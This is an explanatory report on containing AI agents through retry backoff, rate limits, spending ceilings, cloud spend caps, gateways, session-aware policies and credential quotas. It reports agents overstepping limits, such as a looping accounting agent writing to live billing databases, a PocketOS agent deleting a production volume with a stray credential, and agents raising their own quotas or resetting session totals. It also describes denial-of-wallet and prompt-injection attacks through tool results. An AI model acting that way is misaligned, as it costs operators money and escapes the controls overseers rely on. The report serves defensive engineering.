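A refused program often tries again, which can make an overload worse. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 clients that switch to a backup AI provider at the same moment. The provider accepts 15 requests a minute, and the refused clients all retry every two seconds. If 15 get through, the other 85 make 2,550 attempts in the next minute. If the provider counts refused attempts towards the limit, the clients can keep the limit exhausted indefinitely. If it counts only accepted requests, the queue clears in about six minutes, but the provider has to refuse thousands of requests before then.

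The usual remedy is exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure. A client that waits 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 seconds makes four retries in the first minute instead of 30. For 85 clients, that reduces 2,550 attempts to 340. Each client should also add a random delay, known as jitter, so that they don't all retry at the same moments. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* also recommends limiting the number of retries.

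Some requests will never succeed, however long the client waits. At Let's Encrypt, clients with expired domains or faulty settings made nearly half of all order attempts. Frank reports that Let's Encrypt now counts consecutive failures for each account and domain and pauses the ones that keep failing. An agent that repeats a hopeless call needs to be paused in a similar way. It is best for the harness to enforce the wait and the maximum number of retries, since a model that decides when to retry may try again immediately.

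A retry can also repeat an action that worked. If a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay again. *OpenPort Protocol* recommends that the agent reuse the same identifier, called an idempotency key, when it retries a write. The service can then recognise the duplicate and avoid paying twice.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents in response to events in a software project, such as a new bug report. The agent has read-only access, so to post a comment or open an issue, it writes a structured request. A separate job with its own permissions then carries out the permitted requests, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

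Several controls in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* limit how agents set off more agents. Issues and comments created by the system's own account do not start workflows, so an agent that answers an issue can't trigger itself with its answer. By default, a run may assign only one task to another agent and start only one other workflow. If each run could start three agents, the fifth generation would contain 243. With a limit of one, it contains one, although the chain could still continue indefinitely. The `stop-after` setting can end the chain by blocking new runs after a set time, such as 48 hours.

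Raising these limits does not remove the fixed delays of 10 seconds between agent assignments and 5 seconds between workflow starts, which nobody can switch off. The agent's part of a run times out after 20 minutes unless the project sets a different limit.

Concurrency groups limit how many runs can overlap. GitHub's *Concurrency Control* describes one group for each workflow and issue, so work on different issues can run in parallel. Another group allows only one agent job at a time for each AI engine, such as Copilot. When someone adds commits to a proposed code change, the system cancels the outdated run, but it doesn't cancel runs for issues.

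Projects can also limit how often each user starts a workflow, for example to five runs an hour, and the system cancels any run above the limit. By default, the limit exempts everyone with write access. An agent that starts workflows from a developer's account would probably be exempt, unless the project removes the exemption.

These controls mainly limit how many agents run and for how long. A single permitted run can still propose a very large change, so the project needs scope caps as well.

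### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a toolkit that checks each agent action against rules before it runs. The toolkit assigns each agent to one of four privilege levels, called rings, each with its own token-bucket settings. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* gives the defaults in the first three columns below, and the last two columns are calculated from b + rT.

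| Ring | Permits per second | Capacity | Most calls in a minute | Most calls in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 100 | 200 | 6,200 | 8,640,200 |
| 1 (privileged) | 50 | 100 | 3,100 | 4,320,100 |
| 2 (standard) | 20 | 40 | 1,240 | 1,728,040 |
| 3 (sandbox) | 5 | 10 | 310 | 432,010 |

By default, more trusted agents get more calls. That makes sense for sharing capacity but works poorly for limiting damage, because the agents that can do the most harm per action (h) may also take the most actions (N). Operators can change the defaults or make dangerous calls use more permits. If a permanent deletion used ten permits, a sandbox agent could make 31 deletions in the first minute instead of 310.

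When an agent moves to another ring, it gets a new, full bucket. The limiter keeps a separate bucket for each agent in each session, so a new session apparently brings a full bucket too. An operator who relies on these limits should make sure that agents can't start sessions freely.

Another limiter checks each web request against two buckets, one for the agent and one for the whole system, and allows the request only if both have permits. It warns the caller once 80% of the capacity is used. If either bucket is empty, it returns a 429 response with the time to wait.

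Microsoft's example code terminates an agent at its eleventh refusal. A sandbox agent stuck in a loop of 20 calls a second would run out of permits in about 0.7 seconds. It would reach its eleventh refusal about 0.7 seconds later, after roughly 17 successful calls. An agent that wrongly deletes four records a second would never be refused and could delete 345,600 in a day. The operator would have to add a daily limit to catch it.

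## Stopping runaway loops with spending ceilings

A runaway loop can be expensive even if it changes nothing. Each time an agent calls its AI model, the provider charges for the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model reads and writes. Many tools also charge per call. Limits on deletions or emails don't track these charges. A spending ceiling tracks them and blocks further spending once they reach a set amount, whereas an alert only reports them.

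### How the costs run away

Many loops start when a call fails and the agent tries again. Unlike an ordinary program, which usually repeats the same call, an agent may reword the request or switch tools each time, so a check for identical failures can miss the loop.

A runaway loop cost a financial services company about $50,000. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes the case, and Churchill (2026) retells it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An accounting agent was reconciling anomalies in the company's ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. Although nobody had attacked the agent, it kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The agent also disrupted live transactions because it could write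 directly to the billing databases.

On average, each call cost about $3.33 and the agent spent over $800 a minute. A ceiling of $500 would have stopped it after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds. That would probably have reduced the disruption too, although even a few calls could have written incorrect data to the databases.

Loops also become more expensive as they continue. The model needs the earlier conversation to carry on with a task, so each new call includes the previous tool results, and the provider charges for them again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the first request contains P model tokens and each tool result adds T, the total input over k calls is:

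**k × P + k(k − 1)/2 × T**

With P = 5,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls use 95,000 model tokens of input and 100 calls use 5.45 million, or 57 times as much. At $3 per million model tokens, the cost rises from 29 cents to $16.35. Many providers discount repeated text, which lowers these amounts, but the total still grows faster than the number of calls.

An agent's work can also trigger more work. GitHub prevents one version of this by not starting workflows from issues that its own system account created. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes another version in Claude Code, which compacts long conversations to free up space. In some cases it got stuck compacting repeatedly, and one user spent $235 in four days.

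An agent can run up a large bill without looping. In May 2026 an agent working on a scan of DN42, a hobbyist network for practising internet routing, set up oversized infrastructure on AWS and ran up $6,531 in 24 hours. Wiggers's InfoQ article *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* mentions the case as a warning that cloud billing data lags by about a day. Rented servers continue to incur charges after the agent stops making calls, so limiting calls does little to control this spending. It is better to cap the combined hourly cost of everything the agent has running. The DN42 agent's bill averaged $272 an hour. A cap of $5 an hour would have limited its spending on rented servers to $120 a day.

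### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan searched public bug reports on GitHub for cases where agents had spent more than their users intended. The catalogue has 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns. In another 28, a project's developers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. A further 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline. The largest reported loss was about $2,150, far below the accounting agent's bill.

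Khan also sorted the entries by cause. The counts cover all 110 entries, including those without a confirmed overrun:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs missing from reports or hard to see | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget control | 12 |
| Work spread across several agents | 11 |
| Settings silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

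Retry loops are the largest group, but only by a small margin, and the sorting was not very reliable. When a second person sorted the same entries, the two agreed only moderately on causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement). They agreed much better on which entries were about poor visibility of costs (0.78) and on whether an entry was, for instance, a bug or a feature request (0.84). The count of 63 confirmed overruns is therefore more reliable than the count of 27 retry loops.

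The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose only projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub that had either a budget setting or a complaint about runaway costs. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and the last term probably favoured loops over other causes. The catalogue also omits commercial products with private bug reports, such as Cursor. To check whether the search terms had created the pattern, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost complaints and found likely cases in 12 of them. Only one person classified those cases, often from just the title and first comment.

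Khan labels 27 of the 110 entries as fixed bugs and 55 as unfixed bugs. The fixes usually came quickly, some on the same day, but Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it. A ceiling limits the cost of bugs that nobody has found or fixed yet.

### Alerts, late checks and reservations

Suppose an agent has spent $9.90 of its $10 budget, and its next call will cost $2. With only an alert, that call and all later ones go ahead until someone reads the alert and acts. If billing data arrived a day late, the alert would have gone out most of a day after the accounting agent's loop ended.

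A system that checks the total after each call lets this one through, finds that the agent has spent $11.90, and refuses the next. That small overshoot hardly matters for a single agent making cheap calls, but overshoot becomes important when calls are expensive or many run at once. If 50 calls at $2 each start while the total is still below the limit, the overshoot can reach $100.

To avoid any overshoot, the system has to set the money aside before the call:

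1. It estimates the most the call could cost, from the length of the request, the longest answer allowed and the provider's prices.
2. If the estimate is more than the remaining budget, it refuses the call. Otherwise it subtracts the estimate.
3. When the call finishes, it returns the difference between the estimate and the actual charge.

In the example, only 10 cents remain, so the system refuses the $2 call and the total stays at $9.90.

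Khan compared these methods on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, with a budget of two cents. Three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, relied on their built-in step limits. Two other set-ups tracked spending but checked it only after each call. All five overspent in all 30 of their runs, while Khan's own program, which reserved the money beforehand, never did. Step limits did especially badly in a related test with a budget of about half a cent, where spending exceeded the cap by up to 1,395%.

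The 30 runs are weaker evidence than they look because Khan used a setting that makes a model answer almost identically each time, but the program also stayed within budget in 160 runs that varied more. With a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same estimates did just as well, so the protection came from reserving the money. Khan's more elaborate programming technique made a difference only when several agents shared a budget.

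### What a reservation costs

A reservation has to cover the worst case, so it is usually too high. Khan measured how much three types of estimate reserved compared with what the calls actually cost:

| Estimate | Reserved, as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the size of the request in bytes | 2.51 (median), 6.20 (mean) | Negligible |
| Adaptive | 2.11 (median) | Negligible |
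| Count of model tokens before the call | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The unused part of the reserved money is returned after the call, so a high estimate doesn't raise the bill, but near the end of the budget it can block calls that the remaining money would cover. At the fixed estimate's median overestimate, a call that will cost 40 cents needs about a dollar to be available. In a trial with a budget of five cents, Khan's program completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 with almost a cent left, enough for about five more tasks.

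Counting the model tokens first avoids most of this waste but adds 1.5 to 3 minutes across 100 calls. That delay is reasonable when calls are expensive or the budget is nearly exhausted. For cheap calls, a rough estimate and a slightly larger budget are usually enough.

Hidden reasoning makes the estimate unreliable. Before answering, reasoning models produce text that the user doesn't see but the provider charges for. According to Khan, the limit on answer length does not cap this hidden text. If a request allows 2,000 output tokens and the model produces another 30,000 while reasoning, the output costs 16 times the amount reserved for it. A larger safety margin might be enough for one task but too small for a harder one. Khan reports that first attempts to set such a margin have been wrong by a factor of about ten.

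For these models, Khan recommends the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit, with the reservation as a second layer. If a provider offers a limit that covers hidden and visible output together, the estimate should use that limit.

The charge reported after a call can also be wrong. If a program cancels a response partway through, the final usage figure may never arrive, but the provider can still charge for what it generated. It is safest to treat the whole reservation as spent until the bill shows otherwise. The same applies to failed calls, because a retry loop consists mostly of them and refunding them all could hide its cost.

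### Defences against denial-of-wallet attacks

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker runs up a victim's costs. Zhang and colleagues studied attacks in which a malicious tool returns a long, plausible result and suggests another call. The result stays in the agent's context, so the victim pays for it again on every later call. The attacker needs control of a tool that the agent already uses, but not access to the victim's account.

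The tests covered six families of models. The 69 attack sessions that could be priced cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost 2.5 cents. These amounts are small, but the experiments had explicit limits on turns and budgets, and a company may run thousands of sessions.

The defence consists of four limits, which the program running the agent checks before it sends the next request to the model. Zhang and colleagues tried three sets of thresholds:

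| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Model tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth between turns, in model tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth relative to the first request* | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
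| Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

*Applies only if the growth is also above 2,000 model tokens.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against each of three sets of limits, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and a provider's limit on request size had already blocked the other two. An attacker who knows the thresholds can stay just below some of them. In seven sessions constructed to do this, the moderate limits still kept the cost to 10.5 cents or less. The cost slightly exceeded 10 cents because the cost limit only stops calls after the one that crosses it.

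The growth limits contributed most to containing the attacks. Without them, the remaining limits typically stopped the attacks a few turns later, and for five of the six attack types the cost before the stop was 4 to 15 times as high. The growth limits also caused only 2 false trips in 1,050 normal runs at the moderate setting. Sudden growth is therefore a useful early warning, even for an agent that faces no attacker. Growth limits would not catch a loop that adds only a little text each time, so the cost limit is still necessary.

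The limit on consecutive turns was much less selective. At the moderate setting, it interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. After Zhang and colleagues changed it to account for context growth, it interrupted none of them, though the cost limit still stopped seven.

To reduce those false trips, they tried raising the agent's spending limit from 10 cents to 13 and then 16 cents as it completed set milestones. A separate program checked the milestones, so the agent couldn't raise its limit just by reporting success. The agent completed 22 of 24 tasks this way, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of 10 cents. The average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents.

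The agent with the higher completion rate also had a larger budget, so this comparison doesn't show how much the milestones contributed. A fixed limit of 16 cents might have let as many tasks finish. With milestones, though, an agent stuck at the beginning can waste only 10 cents. Milestones work best for tasks with stages that a program can check, such as passing a set of tests, and would be harder to define for open-ended research.

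The amount of history an agent keeps also affects its costs. Keeping complete tool results cost 21% to 30% more than replacing old ones with short summaries of facts. Deleting the old results saved about as much, but agents then succeeded only 2 times in 12 on tasks that needed the information, compared with 10 or 11 times with summaries. A loop with a summarised history still costs money, so an agent that summarises still needs a spending ceiling.

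Zhang and colleagues also scanned 3,830 public code repositories for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 71 contained any visible safeguard of these types. That number is weak evidence of how many agents run without limits, because the best place for limits is the program that runs the agent, not the tools it calls.

### Google Cloud's spend caps

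For years, the large cloud providers mostly offered budget alerts. In July 2026 Google Cloud introduced spend caps, which block further use of a service once its estimated monthly cost reaches a set amount. They cover four services: the Gemini API, Google's platform for building agents, and two services for running code. Each cap applies to one service in one project, so a company that caps all four at $1,000 each has allowed $4,000 a month per project.

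Spending can overshoot a cap because the cap does not take effect immediately and requests already running continue to the end. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, writes that caps on AI services trigger within minutes of spending reaching the threshold. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that customers pay for any overshoot and advises them to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford.

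A runaway agent may exceed its cap by more than "slightly". The accounting agent spent about $833 a minute. With a five-minute delay, it would have spent nearly $4,200 after reaching the cap, so a company that could afford to lose $5,000 would need a cap of about $800. With a ten-minute delay, the overshoot alone would exceed $8,000, and no cap would keep the loss to $5,000. The company would also have to slow the agent down. At 20 calls a minute, the agent would spend about $67 a minute, and a ten-minute delay would add only about $670.

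Charges can far exceed a spending cap when someone misuses a credential. Morales reported for *Tom's Hardware* that one Google Cloud customer received an $18,000 bill despite a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap. An attacker had used a forgotten public key to send 60,000 requests.

Lifting a cap creates another gap. If a legitimate busy period triggers a $1,000 cap on the 10th of the month and an administrator lifts it, the cap will not trigger again that month unless the administrator also raises the amount. Google Cloud doesn't allow changes to the amount while the cap is blocking the service, so the administrator has to lift the cap before editing it. Anyone who lifts a cap should set a new amount straight away, and agents should not have permission to lift or edit caps.

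At the start of each month, the count returns to zero and blocked services resume. As with any fixed window, spending around the reset can reach twice the cap. If nobody has fixed the fault that triggered the cap on the 30th, it can run up charges again on the 1st.

Google Cloud's caps leave data in place and don't stop charges for persistent resources such as storage and running servers. They would do little to limit spending like the DN42 agent's, which came from infrastructure left running.

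### AWS's spend limits

AWS announced monthly spend limits in September 2026 and initially released them to a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses the whole project and stops its resources, which would include any servers that an agent had set up and left running. AWS keeps the data at first but permanently deletes it if the customer does nothing for 90 days.

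AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay for the project before tax. In its instructions for reactivating a paused project, it refers to usage that it did not charge for, so it apparently doesn't bill for at least some usage beyond the limit, while Google Cloud bills for all of it.

A limit must be at least $20 and at least as high as AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, which takes the previous month into account. This minimum keeps ordinary variation in spending from stopping a project, but it can prevent a company from setting a tight limit for an agent that shares a project with expensive systems. Giving the agent its own project, with little spending history, solves this and keeps its overruns from pausing anything else.

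Customers can also switch on three controls that act before the project reaches its limit, based on when AWS expects that to happen:

| Time before the expected date | What AWS does |
|---|---|
| About 7 days | Blocks new resources |
| About 5 days | Pauses idle resources |
| About 4 days | Stops the most expensive active resources |

Some effects of these controls are harder to reverse than those of the limit itself, although AWS presents the controls as gentler. Blocking new resources doesn't affect running systems, but it stops a website from adding servers when traffic rises. A backup server kept for emergencies could easily count as idle, which means that over 14 days it has used less than 5% of its processor at peak and less than 5 MB of network traffic a day.

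The control for expensive resources is the riskiest. If a virtual server is among the main costs, AWS copies its disks and then terminates it. The customer can start a new server from the copies, but AWS releases the old one's fixed network address. If the main cost is reserved capacity for an AI model, AWS deletes the reservation. If that capacity serves a model the customer has fine-tuned, AWS also deletes the model's weights, and the customer has to train it again. AWS stops databases without deleting anything, but they restart automatically after seven days and AWS may have to stop them again.

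All this can happen while the project is below its limit, because the controls respond to a forecast. A company that has fine-tuned a model should keep a copy of the weights elsewhere if possible, or leave this control off. The forecast is also better suited to slow overruns than to runaway agents. The DN42 agent ran up its whole bill in one day, which is less time than any of the three controls is meant to provide.

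### Should hard caps be the default?

Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services with usage-based prices should, by default, cut customers off at a set amount. Coding agents make it easy to start using paid services without thinking much about the cost. An emailed warning doesn't help someone who is asleep when it arrives. Customers who don't want a cap could tick a clearly worded box and accept the charges.

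The usual objection to spending ceilings is that businesses don't want a live service to fail because it exceeded a budget. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more, though he has no survey to support this. His view is plausible for hobby projects and small companies, but an online shop that earns $5,000 an hour would lose more than $10,000 in sales during an outage of just over two hours.

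A hard cap can also give an attacker a way to shut a service down. An attacker who can trigger expensive requests would only run up the bill if there were no cap, but with a cap the same requests use up the budget and the service stops for everyone. Zhang and colleagues make this point about single sessions, and it applies equally to a monthly cap on a public chatbot. Separate limits for each user would make this attack harder.

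Neither problem is a strong argument against caps as a default. A business with a valuable live service probably has someone who can find and change the setting, while the people most at risk may not know they need a cap. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and had experimented with a chatbot it expected to cost less than $100. Attackers stole the agency's access keys and ran up $14,000 in AI model charges in one day. A default cap of a few hundred dollars would not have disrupted the agency's normal work, and would have prevented most of the loss if AWS had enforced it quickly.

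Giving agents and live services separate budgets avoids much of the conflict. Google Cloud and AWS apply their ceilings by project, so a company can put a hard cap on the project where its agents work and only alerts on the one that runs its shop. Separating the budgets is harder when the agent is the live service, as with a customer service agent. The company then has to compare the cost of an outage with the most the agent could spend before someone stepped in.

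A monthly cap should not be an agent's only ceiling. At the accounting agent's speed, a monthly budget of $3,000 would run out in less than four minutes, leaving the agent unavailable for the rest of the month. An additional ceiling of $20 per task would stop the same fault after about six calls and leave $2,980 for other work.

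## Enforcing limits at gateways and credentials instead of in prompts

Writing "spend no more than $20" in an agent's prompt, the instructions that the model works from, is the simplest way to set a limit, but it doesn't enforce one. The model may miscount, lose the instruction or follow a different one, and then nothing prevents the next purchase. A separate program has to enforce the limit by counting the spending and refusing any purchase that would exceed it.

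### How well agents keep to a stated limit

Models usually respect a limit that is clearly stated and takes one comparison to check. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) reports a test of sixteen models as shopping agents. When a suitable item cost 20% more than the user's ceiling, they bought it in about 0.4% of cases. The test gave the models the comparison between price and limit in a labelled field, which made the limit easy to follow. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents had to assemble a whole basket and apply coupons. Across 22 agent configurations, 85% of the results kept to a stated cap.

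Tracking model tokens is even harder. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair 136 small faulty programs, four times each, under five conditions. The budget was 1,532 model tokens, enough for about two attempts.

| Condition | Programs repaired | Model tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
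| Budget enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Without enforcement, the agent used six times the stated budget, only 8% less than it used with no budget. Enforcement kept the agent within budget but lowered the repair rate by 20 percentage points because the budget was so tight. The agent ran on a fairly small open model, and a stronger one might respond better to a stated budget.

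But stronger models also misjudge their budgets. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, how much more budget they would need to finish various tasks. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, they guessed too low more often than too high. On tasks they went on to fail, they still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget.

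An agent can also lose the instruction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule early in a long task and later asked them to do something the rule prohibited. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. When the harness replaced the older conversation with a short summary, as many harnesses do to save space, the violation rate rose to 30%. For a rule against purchases over $100, it was 43%. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule. Chen asked for very short summaries, which makes losing a rule more likely. Two of the models largely avoided the problem.

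A rule can lose its effect while it is still in the conversation. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that one model's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, although it still included a required incident number every time. Another model was almost unaffected, and formatting rules are only a stand-in for rules about money or data. But a spending limit is also a prohibition, so an agent's correct status reports are poor evidence that it is still observing the limit.

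Finally, an agent may read a web page or email containing text that it mistakes for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Enforced limits hold even when the attack succeeds. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. If the software around it allows one refund per order, up to the price paid, the maximum loss doesn't depend on what the agent reads. With 200 orders of $50 each, V in the bound is $10,000.

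### Telling the agent its budget as well

Telling an agent about an enforced limit can still help, because an agent that knows what it has left can plan. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed web-search agents a count of their remaining tool calls after each step. With 100 calls allowed per tool, the count raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a difficult test from 12.6% to 14.6%. With the count and only 10 calls per tool, it scored 12.8% and cost 31% less than with 100 calls and no count.

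Nabi and colleagues found no such benefit. Stating the enforced budget did slightly worse than adding an unrelated sentence of the same length, and a running countdown didn't help either. The units may explain the difference, since a model can count ten searches but can't easily predict how many tokens its next attempt will use. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation is unproven.

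It is reasonable to state limits in units the agent can count, such as emails or dollars, and have the harness report how much remains after each action. The best place for the limit is the system message, which holds standing instructions that many harnesses don't summarize. Chen found that violations did not increase for rules kept there, but rose by 33 to 50 points for rules in user messages, stored memory or tool results.

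### One call through a gateway

A gateway is a service that an agent's calls must pass through and that can count or refuse them. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, includes one. In August 2026, AWS added rate limits to this gateway, along with rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account.

AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* gives an example in which a group of users called Basic shares 100 requests a minute and each member may make 20. Suppose an agent acting for one of them asks to refund $40:

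1. **Identify.** The gateway reads the user's identity and group from a signed token that comes with the request.
2. **Look up the quota.** It finds every rate limit that applies, here one for the group and one for the user. An entry that names a group or tool takes precedence over a general one.
3. **Count.** If the user has made 19 requests this minute and the group 70, the request passes both limits. If the user had already made 20, the gateway would refuse it, even though the group had requests left.
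4. **Check the rules.** A policy engine decides whether this caller may use the refund tool with these details.
5. **Allow or refuse.** The gateway forwards the request to the refund service or returns an error.
6. **Log.** The system records the decision and, if a rule depends on earlier actions, adds the outcome to the session's history.

The rate limit in step 3 counts requests, so a $40,000 refund counts the same as a $40 one. A cap on the amount has to go into the rules in step 4. AgentCore's rate limits also apply only per second or per minute. A limit of 20 requests a minute allows 28,800 a day, so a daily limit has to be enforced elsewhere.

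The gateway can limit the number of tokens per minute used in calls to AI models. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, the gateway estimates the input tokens before each call and records the actual total afterwards, so usage can briefly exceed the limit. Another setting caps the number of requests in progress.

Because the rate limit is checked before the rules, a request that the rules refuse still counts against the quota. An agent stuck repeating a forbidden call could therefore block permitted work for its user. AWS suggests setting a rate of zero for callers that the rules would refuse anyway.

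Per-user limits also depend on whose identity the agent presents. They apply as usual if the agent exchanges the user's token for one that still identifies the user. If the agent logs in as itself, the gateway no longer connects its calls to that user, so the per-user limits don't apply. AWS recommends adding a limit for the agent's own identity in that case.

Changes to a rate limit take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway, according to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*. An operator who stops an agent by setting its rate to zero has to include that delay in N. At 100 requests a second, the agent could take 3,000 more actions during the delay.

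### Dogwood rules for sequences of actions

AgentCore originally used only Cedar, a policy language that evaluates each request on its own. Cedar can block a $6,000 transfer, but it can't block a $2,000 transfer for being the third in a row. Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, extends Cedar with conditions based on what has already happened in the session.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes one rule that blocks a fourth transfer within five minutes and another that blocks any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more. The second rule allows two transfers of 1,000 within five minutes but blocks a third, so an operator who wants to allow a total of 3,000 has to set a higher threshold. Dogwood can also restrict transfers to accounts the agent has looked up, or make each approval valid for only one transfer.

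A cumulative limit has to count requests when it allows them. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each one arrives, and all three go through. If it adds up the requests it has allowed, it refuses the third. Reserving money before a call to an AI model follows the same principle.

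Another mistake is to write a limit as a permission. In AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a fictional banking agent may trade up to $60,000 per session. After trades totaling $37,000, the system should refuse one of $30,000. But the example code writes the cap as a permission to trade while the total is below $60,000, and a separate rule permits any trade that follows a recent price check. In Dogwood, one matching permission is enough to allow an action unless a prohibition overrides it. If both rules were active, the $30,000 trade would go through after a fresh price check. It is safer to write the cap as a prohibition, as *Authoring temporal policies* does, because no permission can override it.

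Dogwood's totals in AgentCore cover a single session and at most the last 24 hours. The caller supplies the session identifier, so an agent that can choose its own can reset its totals by starting a new session. The harness or another trusted program should set the identifier, and a total that must hold across sessions needs a counter elsewhere. AWS's *Temporal policies* also explains that adding or changing one of these rules ends all active sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history. An agent that had already traded $50,000 under a $60,000 cap could then trade another $60,000. An operator who changes the rules during the day should therefore stop the agents first or carry over the amounts the agents have already used.

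### Quotas on credentials

A gateway can't count calls that bypass it. A quota enforced by the service that carries out the action covers every call made with a credential, whichever program sends it. GitHub and EC2 limit their customers this way, although their limits are often too high to contain damage. A company that runs its own database or refund service can set lower ones.

Each agent should have its own credential. If five agents share one, a fault in any of them can use up the quota for all five, and revoking the credential stops them all. A credential's permissions matter as much as its quota, because the PocketOS agent needed only one request to delete the production volume.

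Some gateways issue their own credentials. LiteLLM, a gateway for AI models, gives users virtual keys with a budget attached. When Khan tested one of these keys, the gateway could determine the cost of each call only after the call returned, so the budget needs the same margin for overshoot as any other limit checked after the action it restricts.

Short-lived keys limit how long a mistake or theft can continue. The attackers who stole a small agency's AWS keys ran up $14,000 in a day, or about $583 an hour on average. If the keys had expired after an hour and the thieves couldn't renew them, the loss at that rate would have been at most about $583. Expiry doesn't limit an agent that can always renew its own key, so a separate service should issue new keys and stop when the task ends or someone halts the agent.

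Payment credentials can restrict a purchase even more closely. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, lets a shopping agent pay with a token that specifies a maximum amount, a merchant and an expiry time. For a $48 printer cartridge, the token might allow one payment of up to $50 to one shop within the next 30 minutes. The payment provider would refuse a charge that was for $500, came from another shop or was made the next day.

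The agent could still buy the wrong cartridge. If it could request new tokens freely, it could also spend $1,000 by requesting twenty $50 tokens. The service that issues the tokens therefore needs a cumulative limit, and only the user or a trusted program should be able to raise it.

### Calls that avoid the gateway

AWS's rules apply to all tool traffic that passes through its gateway, but an agent may reach the same service another way, for example with a stray credential like the one the PocketOS agent used. Knight Capital, a trading firm, had a similar gap because its position limit was not connected to the system that sent its orders.

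The remedy is to make the gateway the only working route to the service. The gateway holds the real credentials and adds them to a request after approving it, so the agent never sees them. The service accepts calls only from the gateway, so a credential found elsewhere won't work from the agent's computer. Operators also need to revoke old keys, and scanning the files an agent can read may reveal forgotten ones. An operator can test this setup by calling the service directly from the agent's environment and checking that the call fails.

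Shell commands are harder to limit because a command that deletes local files doesn't go through any gateway. The script that removed 48,000 files in September didn't either. If the agent doesn't need a shell, removing the shell is safest. Otherwise, the agent should work in an isolated environment that contains only copies of the files and has no network access except through the gateway.

AWS has released Trusted Remote Execution, a program for running scripts on live servers. According to *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, its scripting language has no built-in access to the system. Scripts can use only the operations that the program provides, and the program checks each one against a Cedar policy. A deletion inside a script would therefore be checked. But a cap on total deletions still needs a counter, because Cedar evaluates each operation separately.

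### Agents that can change their own limits

A coding agent with administrator access to a cloud account may be able to raise its own quota, edit a rule or create a new key. It could do this without any bad intention, because raising the limit is an obvious way to finish the job after a "limit exceeded" error.

The agent's credential should have no permission to change rate limits, rules, budgets or keys, or to grant itself that permission. A coding agent can usually edit every file in the project folder, so limits belong in a separate account or repository, where a change requires a person's approval. An alert on every change helps catch mistakes in this separation.

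### When the counter fails

A gateway that can't reach its counter must either fail open, which lets every call through and removes the limit, or fail closed, which refuses every call and stops all the agents.

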